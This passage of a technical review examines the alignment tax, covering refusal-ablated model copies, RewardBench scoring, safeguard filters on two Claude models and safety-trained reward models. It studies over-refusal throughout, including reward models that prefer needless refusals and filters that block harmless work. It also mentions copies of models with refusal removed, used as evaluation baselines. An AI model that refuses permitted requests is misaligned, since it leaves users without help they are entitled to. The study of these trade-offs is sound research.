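Refusals account for only part of the alignment tax. On OR-Bench, Gemma-3 refused 6 percent of the Korean prompts and 1 percent of the English ones, but the tax was 33.0 in Korean and 7.5 in English. When both versions had complied, the most common reason in the explanations from a second judge, GPT-4.1, was that the better answer was more practical or covered more. The differences in the tax closely followed the differences in refusal only on the hardest prompts.

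Most of the figures in the table are below 50 percent, which means that the judge usually preferred the original model, with its safeguards, to the copy with refusal removed. In English, the original Gemma-3 won 82.5 percent of the comparisons. This is probably because removing refusal made the copy worse in other ways, not because the alignment tax is large and negative, as a literal reading would suggest.

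### Whether a copy without refusal is a fair baseline

The ideal baseline would be a version of the model trained only to be helpful, but developers rarely release one, and a pretrained model doesn't behave like an assistant. A reasonable alternative is a copy of the finished model with refusal removed. Making this copy requires no additional training data, so differences in such data can't affect the comparison. However, the copy differs from an unaligned model in at least three ways.

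The first is that the copy is slightly less capable. On ordinary multilingual tests, the copy's English score was 0.6 points below the original's for Llama and about 2.5 points below for the other three models. (The paper describes this gap as a loss due to safety alignment, but the models that kept their safety training scored higher.) The Gemma-3 copy's answers were also typically 71 percent as long as the original's in English, but about the same length in the other languages. A judge that favors thorough answers would therefore lower the copy's score most in English, which would make the loss from safety training look smaller in English than it is. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the extra loss in other languages fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

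Attempts to remove refusal don't always work, either. The Llama copy refused 8 percent of the English XSTest prompts, compared with 7 percent for the original, and gave unsafe responses to only about 30 percent of harmful requests in English. The Gemma-3 copy gave them to 84 percent. Llama's alignment tax of about 50 percent may therefore mean only that the two versions behaved alike.

Finally, the copy starts from the finished model, so it probably keeps most of the other changes that safety training made. If that training had weakened the model's arithmetic, the copy would probably be weak at arithmetic too, and comparing the two would show no loss. The method is therefore useful for measuring how much refusal and excessive caution lower a score, but poorly suited to detecting lost ability.

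When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison on 300 ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous, the extra drop in score in other languages vanished for Qwen2.5 (−0.1 points) and shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma-3. For Qwen2.5, then, the difference between languages is specific to prompts that might set off a refusal. About a third of Gemma-3's difference seems to have some other cause.

They also trained two models of their own from the pretrained Qwen3-8B. Both training sets contained the same 60,000 multilingual examples, but one added 20,000 English safety examples and the other added 20,000 more ordinary multilingual examples. The model without safety data, which is the rare control described at the start, won 57.9 percent of the English comparisons but only 40 to 44 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

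The experiment therefore shows, without relying on the doubtful copy, that safety training made the English answers less helpful. It can't confirm that other languages lose more helpfulness, because it uses the Qwen3 family, where English already had the largest loss. The loss in Chinese was 16.4 points smaller than in English, compared with 1.8 points smaller with the copy.

### Format errors and wrong answers

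An apparent loss of ability may also come from how a model writes its answers. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO on questions about the financial reports that American companies file with regulators. Most of the preference pairs favoured a long, detailed answer over a shorter one with no figures or dates. The rest favoured a call to the right software tool over a call to the wrong one. None of this is safety training, so any loss is an alignment tax but not a safety tax.

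Yuan tested the model on three tasks with 160 items each. In extraction, the model reads a passage and gives the company's stock symbol, the section of the report and the filing date. In tool calling, it writes a structured command for a program. In routing, it sorts a request by replying with one of five fixed labels. The table shows average accuracy over eight training runs that differed only in their random seed.

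| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 |
| Tool calling | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Yuan used the intervals for an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test measures evidence of a change, so a small study can miss a real loss and end with "no significant difference". An equivalence test measures evidence that any change is smaller than a limit set in advance, here 5 points. It succeeds only if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −5 and 5. Yuan required both intervals to meet this condition and at least seven of the eight runs to change by no more than 5 points.

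Extraction passed, but tool calling narrowly failed because one of its intervals extends to −5.31. Both tool-calling intervals lie entirely below zero, so the loss is probably real, though small. *Bioalignment*'s claim that nothing had degraded would be more convincing with a test like this.

Under exact-match scoring, Yuan would also have reported a collapse in extraction, with accuracy averaging only 61.6 percent partway through training. Many of the supposed errors differed from the answer key only in form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Counting both forms as correct raised accuracy to 98.8 percent. Yuan had noticed the problem in pilot runs and fixed the scoring rule before the main experiment, so it is hard to dismiss the rule as a way of rescuing a bad result. A change of form can still matter in practice, since a program that expects "Item 1" may fail when it receives "1", but it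 is much easier to repair than a loss of reading ability.

Routing got much worse. Yuan divided the routing errors into format errors, where the reply doesn't begin with one of the five labels, and content errors, where the label is valid but wrong for the request. The table's first column gives the reward margin, calculated here from the policy's own probabilities rather than a separate reward model's scores. The margin grows as training makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

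| Reward margin | Correct (%) | Format errors (%) | Content errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (step 20) | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 6.73 (end) | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Format errors rose sharply in the middle of training, when the model began to output made-up labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. They then became less common, which explains the partial recovery in accuracy, but content errors kept increasing. Even if every format error at the end of training were counted as correct, accuracy would be only 74.2 percent, almost 20 points below where it started. Format errors therefore account for less than half of the routing loss.

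Content errors don't prove that the model has lost the ability to understand a request, because it may instead be misinterpreting the labels. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt would help distinguish lost ability from misread labels. With InstructGPT, such examples removed most of the apparent loss on DROP.

Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because the training favoured long prose and routing requires a single label. The results fit this explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it. The model may also have done well on extraction partly because the material was familiar, since at least half of the extraction items involved a company and report section that also appeared in the preference data.

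The study used one model with 4 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added parameters in 8 of its 32 layers. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the preference data, and the rejected answers were easy to tell from the chosen ones. The study included no safety tasks. The size of the losses may not carry over to larger models or to preferences from real users, but the scoring error could happen in any test that requires an exact match.

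### One model with two levels of safeguards

Developers can also block harmful requests with filters outside the model, which lowers scores without reducing ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, allow an unusually direct comparison because they have identical weights, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is available only to users Anthropic has vetted. Apart from chance, any difference between their scores must come from the safeguards.

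Anthropic's main table of capability results gives separate scores for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on only one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The test has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, including some in computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Each score had a standard error between 1.6 and 2 points, so the difference of 5.1 points is about twice its own standard error and is probably real. The earlier pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic also described as one underlying model, differed in the same direction, scoring 45 and 42 percent.

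These differences may understate how much the safeguards block. In most of Anthropic's tests, when a safeguard stopped Fable 5.1, an older Claude model took over, so the score includes the older model's work. Blocked tasks instead scored zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, but Anthropic published no Mythos 5.1 score for comparison. The safeguards can also interrupt harmless work. In one set of tests in which Fable 5.1 had to rebuild existing programs, the older model completed at least one step in 72 percent of attempts, but fewer than 1 percent of all steps.

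Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but acknowledged that Fable 5.1's filters would still block some harmless uses. So much of this model's over-refusal comes from the filters, which Anthropic can adjust without retraining. Comparing the two versions doesn't show how much capability the model lost through safety training, because both went through the same training. Anthropic would have to publish the same benchmark scores for the "helpful-only" version it used in some of its safety tests, which has no safeguards.

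## What RewardBench measures and how far its scores can be trusted

So far the measured losses have been in policies. RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models and became the most widely used. If safety training has damaged a reward model's judgement, its scores should fall in the non-safety sections.

### Pairs with a known better answer

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen answer higher, so a model that scored at random would pass 50 percent of items.

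| Section | Items | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong chatbot's answer against a weak one's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer against a polished answer to a slightly different request |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a faulty version |

For most items, Lambert and colleagues paired answers that they had reason to think differed in quality, then checked the pairs by hand, rather than using preferences people had already recorded. The easiest Chat items, for example, pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. These items are so easy that they can reveal only serious damage, and 18 of the 20 best open models in the paper scored above 90 percent on Chat.

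The code items are harder, since the faulty program often differs from the working one by only a token or two. The mathematics items pair a reference solution with a wrong one written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model might pass some of them by recognising the style of the reference solutions, without finding the error. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning items may give clues about which answer is correct. If it does, a reward model could get somewhat worse at judging mathematics and still keep its score.

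The overall score combines these four sections with a fifth, Prior Sets, which averages results on test data from older preference datasets and counts for half as much:

overall = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

RewardBench's overall score counts each section equally despite their different sizes, and within Reasoning the 447 mathematics items together count as much as the 984 code items. One Chat item therefore moves the overall score about 5.5 times as much as one code item.

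Some researchers leave out Prior Sets and report the plain average of the other four sections, which is usually higher. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best model in the 2024 paper, scores 89.0 by the full formula and 90.8 by the plain average. The paper's ranking mixes the two methods. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 88.1, 0.9 points behind ArmoRM, but Gemini's score leaves out Prior Sets. The gap between their plain averages is 2.7 points.

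### Why the Safety section includes harmless prompts

Lambert and colleagues included 250 harmless prompts from XSTest among the Safety items so that a reward model couldn't earn a perfect score by always preferring refusals. For these prompts, the chosen answer helps and the rejected one refuses. One prompt asks, "How do I best describe an assassination in a book I'm writing?" The chosen answer gives ordinary writing advice, such as setting the scene and building tension. The rejected answer declines on the grounds that writing about violence can have real-world consequences, and suggests a story with positive values instead.

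Scores on the separate parts of the section reveal three kinds of reward model. The table gives the percentage of items passed.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 |

ArmoRM usually scores refusals higher for dangerous requests and helpful answers higher for harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scores refusals higher even for most of the harmless prompts, so a policy trained against it would probably learn to refuse too often. UltraRM-13B usually scores helpful answers higher, including for dangerous requests.

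The section average is a poor measure of over-refusal because a refusal is the correct choice in 490 of the 740 items. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 66 percent, and one that always preferred helping would score 34 percent.

The Safety averages printed in the 2024 paper favor refusal even more. They match the scores on the separate parts only if the weights of the two XSTest groups are swapped, so that the 154 harmful items count as 250 and the 250 harmless ones as 154. This looks like a mistake, since the paper states that each item in the section counts equally. With the swapped weights, a model that always preferred refusing would score 79 percent. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat gets 76.3 for Safety in the paper, but would get 71.2 if each item counted equally. The harmless XSTest score by itself is a better check for over-refusal than the Safety average.

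### A gain in safety can hide losses elsewhere

Suppose safety training raises a reward model's Safety score by 10 points and lowers each of the other three sections by 2. The plain average of the four sections changes by

(10 − 2 − 2 − 2) / 4 = +1

The overall score has gone up, although the reward model has become worse at judging everything except safety. With the full formula and an unchanged Prior Sets score, the rise is 0.9. A 10-point gain in Safety can offset a loss of up to 3.3 points in each of the other sections.

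A higher overall score is therefore not evidence of a negative tax. A general suite can measure the tax only if it leaves out the ability the training was meant to improve. In this example, the safety tax is the 2-point drop in the average of Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning.

### Small drops and chance

Even a drop in the relevant section may be due to chance. Suppose we test a reward model on the 358 Chat items before and after safety training. If it fails 8 items it used to pass and passes 3 it used to fail, its score falls by 5 items, or 1.4 percentage points.

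The items whose result didn't change say nothing about whether the model got better or worse, so an exact paired test looks only at the 11 that did. If training had no real effect on Chat, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like 11 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 3 or fewer heads is

(1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2¹¹ = 232 / 2,048 ≈ 0.11

Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this to about 0.23. If nothing had really changed, a split at least this uneven would still occur almost a quarter of the time, so the drop is no reason to believe in a tax. It doesn't rule one out either; that would take an equivalence test like the one Yuan used for the financial questions.

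The probability depends on how many items changed in each direction, not only on the size of the drop. If 8 items newly fail and none newly pass, the score falls by 2.2 points and the probability is below 0.01. The score falls by the same amount if 28 newly fail and 20 newly pass, but the probability is then about 0.3. A reader needs the results for individual items to tell these cases apart, but papers usually print only section scores. Lambert and colleagues released the score of every answer for the models they tested, which makes the paired test possible.

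Pass-or-fail scoring is also crude, because a reward model's preference for the right answer can weaken a lot without reversing. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the chosen answer. It computes this probability twice for each pair, once with the original text and once after a change such as adding typing errors or altering the format. It then tests whether the average probability has fallen, and standardizes the average fall by dividing it by the standard deviation of the differences. This can detect a general weakening even when few of the model's choices have changed.

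The same test could compare a reward model before and after safety training, but reward models have no common scale. If training halved every score, a margin of 2 would become 1 and the probability would drop from 88 to 73 percent, even though the model would still rank every pair the same way. Zang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the text and keeping the reward model fixed.

Neither test accounts for variation between training runs. Two reward models trained on the same data with the same settings will not agree on every item, so a developer who trains only one model with the safety data and one without can't tell how much of the difference between them comes from that data.

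### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the benchmark with harder items, and several of its researchers had also worked on the original. The first version took its prompts from existing tests, some of which developers also use to evaluate policies, so a reward model might do well because it or its backbone had seen the material. About 70 percent of the new prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and the researchers checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations.

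| Subset | Items | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | The answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The appropriate refusal |
| Focus | 495 | The answer to the question actually asked |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers, without a strong favourite among them |

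Except in the Ties subset, each item has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes only if it gives the good answer the highest score. Guessing therefore yields 25 percent on these items. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subsets.

Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format. A reward model that ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly would pass only 73 percent of four-answer items (0.9³) if its three comparisons were independent. The format alone probably lowers scores by less than that, because all three comparisons involve the same good answer and so are not fully independent. The rest presumably comes from harder material. Precise Instruction Following was the hardest subset for nearly all the leading models, and the best score on it was 66.3 percent.

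Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. The score depends on whether a reward model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the lowest-rated correct answer and the highest-rated incorrect one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, blue 2.8 and green 2.6, and gives a wrong answer 1.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so it meets both conditions. If it gave red 5.0, blue 3.0 and green 1.5, it would still rank every correct answer above the wrong one, but the spread of 3.5 would exceed the gap of 0.5. A policy trained on those scores would gain more by always saying "red" than by learning to avoid wrong answers.

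The first RewardBench is a better check for needless refusal than RewardBench 2 because it includes harmless XSTest prompts. According to the description of RewardBench 2, every item in its Safety subset combines one refusal, or partial refusal, with three answers that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would do very well on this subset, and none of the other five subsets tests for needless refusal.

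The new benchmark also provides a real example of a loss that an average score doesn't show. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same backbone on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu with 270,000 pairs and Skywork with 80,000. Skywork's makers had selected its pairs to do well on existing benchmarks. The results below are for the best model trained on each collection.

| Backbone | Training data | Average | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
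|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 63.5 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| | Skywork | 66.7 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| | Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| | Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| | Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

On both backbones, the Skywork model has a higher average score and judges safety better, but it is 11 to 13 points worse at spotting factual errors. That gap can't be read as a safety tax, because the two training collections differ in much more than their safety content. Still, a developer choosing by average score would have picked the model that is much worse at spotting factual errors. Training on both collections closed nearly all of the gap, much as mixing in other data helped policies.

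### Selecting answers and training policies

A reward model's benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the model will perform in practice. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues did not yet know whether RewardBench scores did, and they called finding out a crucial next step. Malik and colleagues tested two uses of reward models, selecting answers and training policies, and got very different results for the two.

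RewardBench 2 tested selection by having a fixed policy write 16 answers to each prompt from seven common tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and its highest-scoring answer to each prompt was selected, as in best-of-n sampling. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Among the benchmark's subsets, Factuality had the highest correlation overall, and Math was an especially good predictor of results in mathematics and coding.

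The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. The researchers had tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them was a weak test of the reward model. The benchmark may therefore be less predictive with a stronger policy. None of the seven tests measures safety, so the 0.87 figure applies only to general ability.

For training, they ran PPO from the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. In the table, "matched" means the reward model came from the policy's own Tulu family and had been trained on prompts like those used in PPO.

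| Reward models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 matched | 76.2 to 85.9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 2 from the same family, trained only on Skywork data | 87.1 to 88.3 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 with a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone | 88.6 to 89.3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| 3 trained on flipped labels, as a control | 21.9 to 67.9 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

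The five mismatched reward models had the five highest scores on the first RewardBench, but each produced a worse policy than any of the nine matched models did. The reward model with the best RewardBench 2 score raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. In this experiment, sharing a pretrained Llama model was not enough. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ only in their later training, yet pairing them removed most of the benefit of PPO. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

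Because of the mismatched models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 across all 17 models, about 0.2 without the worst of the three deliberately bad ones, and −0.72 without all three. The last figure is negative mostly because the researchers included five mismatched models with high scores, so it doesn't mean that good scores are harmful in general. The benchmark can identify a badly broken reward model, but these results give no reason to expect it to pick the best of several good ones.

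The nine matched models bear more directly on the alignment tax. Their RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies trained on them differ by only 1.2, and the reward model with the lowest score produced one of the better policies. So the rough proportionality that Askell and colleagues predicted did not appear above a fairly low threshold. A safety tax of a few points on a reward model's benchmark score may not measurably weaken the policy if the loss is spread thinly across skills. The nine-test average could still hide a larger loss in a single skill.

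Scores also vary between training runs. Two of the matched reward models have the same listed backbone, data and settings, as do two of those with a Llama backbone. Within each pair, the RewardBench 2 scores differ by about 1 point, and so do the scores of the resulting policies. A safety tax of 1 point, measured from one run of each kind, could be due entirely to this variation.

Other benchmarks did no better at predicting PPO results. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues published in 2024, has one part based on people's choices between chatbot answers and another based on correct and incorrect answers to five standard tests. On the correctness part, the three reward models with a Llama backbone scored 63.7 to 64.6, above all nine matched models, whose best score was 61.6. On the human-preference part, they scored about the same as the best matched model. Across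 the 17 models, the first RewardBench correlates closely with both parts of PPE (0.94 and 0.97), but the three deliberately bad models inflate these correlations because they score low on everything and stretch the range.

Accuracy predicts so little about training partly because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers also affects how well the policy learns.

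### Social bias and rank on the benchmark

A good score is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in areas the benchmark doesn't test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 reward models on tests of safety, moral judgement and social bias, and compared the results with RewardBench scores for the 24 models that had them. Of those 24, 13 were dedicated reward models and 11 were policies trained with DPO, which can act as reward models because the change in an answer's probability during training serves as a score.

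The bias test used StereoSet, in which each item has a short context and three possible continuations: one that is a stereotype, one that contradicts it, and one unrelated to the context. The bias measure is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often a reward model scored the contradicting continuation above the stereotype. It is zero when the model has no overall preference between the two. The table shows the Spearman correlation between this measure and the RewardBench score. The first row uses average accuracy on three tests that have right answers, covering safety, moral norms and ethics.

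| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding stereotypes, overall | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Religion | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Gender | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Models that rank higher on RewardBench are better at recognising safe and morally acceptable answers and more likely to avoid stereotypes about race and religion. Rank has no statistically significant correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes, or with the size of a model's gender bias in a second test, in which sentences differ only in their pronouns (correlation −0.09).

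Even the positive results may have little to do with rank. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same backbone family, the correlations for race and religion disappeared (−0.06 and −0.01). Newer backbone families tend to score higher on RewardBench and to avoid these stereotypes, so the family predicts bias better than the benchmark does. But the comparison covered 24 models, with fewer than four in some families, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

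Opposite tendencies cancel out in the average here too. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has an overall log-odds of −0.04, which is almost neutral, but it gave the higher score to the continuation that contradicts the stereotype in about 57 percent of the items on race and only 36 percent of those on gender.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found a trade-off that resembles an alignment tax. They compared how reward models scored the stereotypical continuation and the irrelevant one. A model that takes context into account should usually prefer the stereotype, because it fits the context. Four of the five models they studied closely did so in 87 to 95 percent of items. The fifth, InternLM2-7B-Reward, was the best at avoiding stereotypes, but it preferred the irrelevant sentence 56 percent of the time. Across 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to prefer the irrelevant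 sentence more (a correlation of 0.63). A model with this tendency might pass over relevant answers when used for best-of-n sampling, though the researchers did not test this.

The result for InternLM2 depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, the model preferred the irrelevant sentence in only about 13 percent of items, in line with the other four models. Its overall preference for avoiding stereotypes also reversed. Wording had an even larger effect on one of the ethics tests, where a different prompt raised the accuracy of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the highest-ranked of the five on RewardBench, from 39 to almost 100 percent on the same pairs.

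## Reward models trained or edited for safety

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 provide at least a partial check on whether safety training lowers a reward model's scores outside RewardBench's Safety section, though none was designed to measure an alignment tax. Three trained reward models on safety data. The fourth edited already trained reward models to stop them from rewarding polished but wrong answers, which carries a similar risk of side effects.

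### Safety rules chosen for each pair

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes RAMO, a reward model made by training Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 for two passes over about 1,000 preference pairs. The Skywork model was open and already did well on RewardBench. In late January 2025, RAMO had the highest Safety score on RewardBench's public leaderboard, ahead of more than 160 other models.

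The labels came from written rules rather than from people. GPT-4 wrote 400 rules, and the researchers kept the 100 that overlapped least. For example, one rule favours answers that condemn violence, and another favours answers that protect the user's privacy. Llama3-70B then judged whether each answer followed a rule, choosing "Yes", "No" or "Irrelevant". An answer's score on a rule is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", so it stays near zero when the rule is irrelevant to the conversation.

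Most rules don't help to separate two particular answers, because both answers follow them or neither does. Li and colleagues therefore used only five rules for each pair, the five with the highest values of

|score of answer A − score of answer B| + γ · similarity(prompt, rule)

The first term is larger for rules on which the answers' scores differ more. The second is larger for rules closer to the subject of the prompt, and is weighted by γ, which the researchers set to 2. Suppose a user asks for advice on running a social media account, and only answer A mentions privacy. If A scores 0.9 on the privacy rule, B scores 0.1, and the rule's similarity to the prompt is 0.2, the rule's value is 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2. A rule about honesty might have a higher similarity of 0.25, but if both answers score 0.9 on it, its value is 0 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

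The answer with the higher average score on the five rules becomes the chosen answer. Rating two answers on 100 rules takes 200 judgements, so the researchers also trained a small model on 63,000 comparisons to predict the five rules directly.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the rules with the largest score differences between two answers carry the most information about which answer is better. One of those assumptions, that a rule is more informative the more its two scores differ, is nearly the conclusion itself. In practice, a large difference may concern something the user doesn't care about.

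This seems to have happened in one of the paper's own examples. A user asked the model to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character from the sitcom *Friends*. A cheerful answer beat a sarcastic one under the selected rules, which covered rudeness, judgemental language and suitability for children, among other things. Many people would have preferred the sarcastic answer. A reward model trained on such labels may score politeness above doing what the user asked.

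The table compares the starting model with RAMO and with two versions trained for different lengths of time.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96.6 | 87.9 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| RAMO (1,000 pairs, 2 passes) | 92.2 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 1,000 pairs, 3 passes | 95.3 | 85.5 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
| 2,000 pairs, 1 pass | 81.6 | 87.9 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

RAMO gained 2.4 points on Safety, but its average on the other three sections fell from 93.3 to 91.6, an alignment tax of about 1.8 points. The version with three passes lost the same amount on average, and the version with 2,000 pairs lost 6 points. Li and colleagues call RAMO competitive on chat and reasoning, and it does compare well with most of the other models they list, though not with the model it started from.

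The net drop on Chat, 16 of the 358 items, is probably not an accident of which items the section contains. The starting model had failed only 12 items, so at most 12 could have changed from fail to pass, and at most 28 from pass to fail. The exact paired test gives a p-value below 0.02 for a split of 28 to 12, and a lower one for any split with fewer new passes.

It is less clear how much of the drop would recur in another training run. The three trained versions have almost identical Safety scores, but their Chat scores range from 81.6 to 95.3. The different training settings may explain that range, or it may be mostly random variation. The paper gives only one set of general scores for each setting, which isn't enough to tell. A developer who checked only the Safety score could not have distinguished a version that lost 1 point on Chat from one that lost 15.

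RAMO also preferred needless refusals somewhat more often than the starting model did. Its accuracy on XSTest's harmless prompts was 93.2 percent, down from 96.4. Longer training made this worse. With 1,000 pairs, accuracy on these prompts fell from 94.0 percent after one pass to 90.0 after four, while the Safety score stayed between 94.5 and 95.1. Most of the gain in Safety came from DoNotAnswer, a group of 136 questions that a model should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 77.2 to 91.2 percent.

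A second experiment shows that the rule-based labels contribute to this preference for refusal. Li and colleagues trained reward models with two sets of labels on the same pairs from Anthropic's published human-preference data.

| Pairs | Labels | Safety | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Human | 92.4 | 95.8 |
| | Rules | 93.6 | 91.6 |
| 5,000 | Human | 91.2 | 94.0 |
| | Rules | 93.7 | 89.6 |

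Each comparison uses the same prompts and answers, so apart from random variation, the labels must account for most of the difference. Each figure averages two runs, and the differences on the harmless prompts are several times larger than the spread between runs. The rules made the reward models better at recognising when a prompt should be refused, but worse at recognising when it should be answered.

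The same method could have shown whether the safety labels caused RAMO's losses on Chat and Reasoning, or whether any further training on its 1,000 pairs would have done the same. Li and colleagues trained other models on those pairs, using labels from random rules, from all 100 rules or directly from GPT-4. But they published only those models' Safety scores, which ranged from 92.8 to 93.9, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

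The 2.4-point gain in Safety may be slightly inflated too, because the researchers chose five rules and a γ of 2 after comparing results on RewardBench's Safety section, which they also used as their final test.

### Removing misleading pairs from the safety data

RAMO began as a finished reward model, which provides a clear baseline for comparison. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead started with two instruction-tuned language models, the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, and trained them as reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The smaller model scored 92.30 on Safety and 89.39 on Chat, and the larger one scored 94.86 and 89.11.

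These scores alone can't show a tax. The backbones had no layer for scoring answers before training, so there are no earlier scores to compare them with. A suitable baseline would be the same backbone trained on 102,000 ordinary preference pairs, but Shi and colleagues don't include one. A Chat score of 89 is somewhat low for such an easy section, but the models are also small.

The paper's main contribution is a way to find pairs that teach a reward model the wrong lesson about safety. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of many simpler features. For an activation vector x, the features are

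z = TopK( W(x − b) )

where W and b are learned. TopK keeps the 64 largest of the 16,384 values and sets the rest to zero, and a second matrix then rebuilds x from what is left. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to respond to a recognisable theme.

To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared how strongly each one responded to chosen and rejected answers:

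s = (h-chosen − h-rejected) / (h-chosen + h-rejected + C)

Here h is the feature's total activation over all answers of one kind, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 percent of the time.

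The descriptions still warrant some caution. The top-ranked feature has an s of 0.59, so it is more active in the chosen, safer answers, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature may respond to any discussion of such material, including a refusal.

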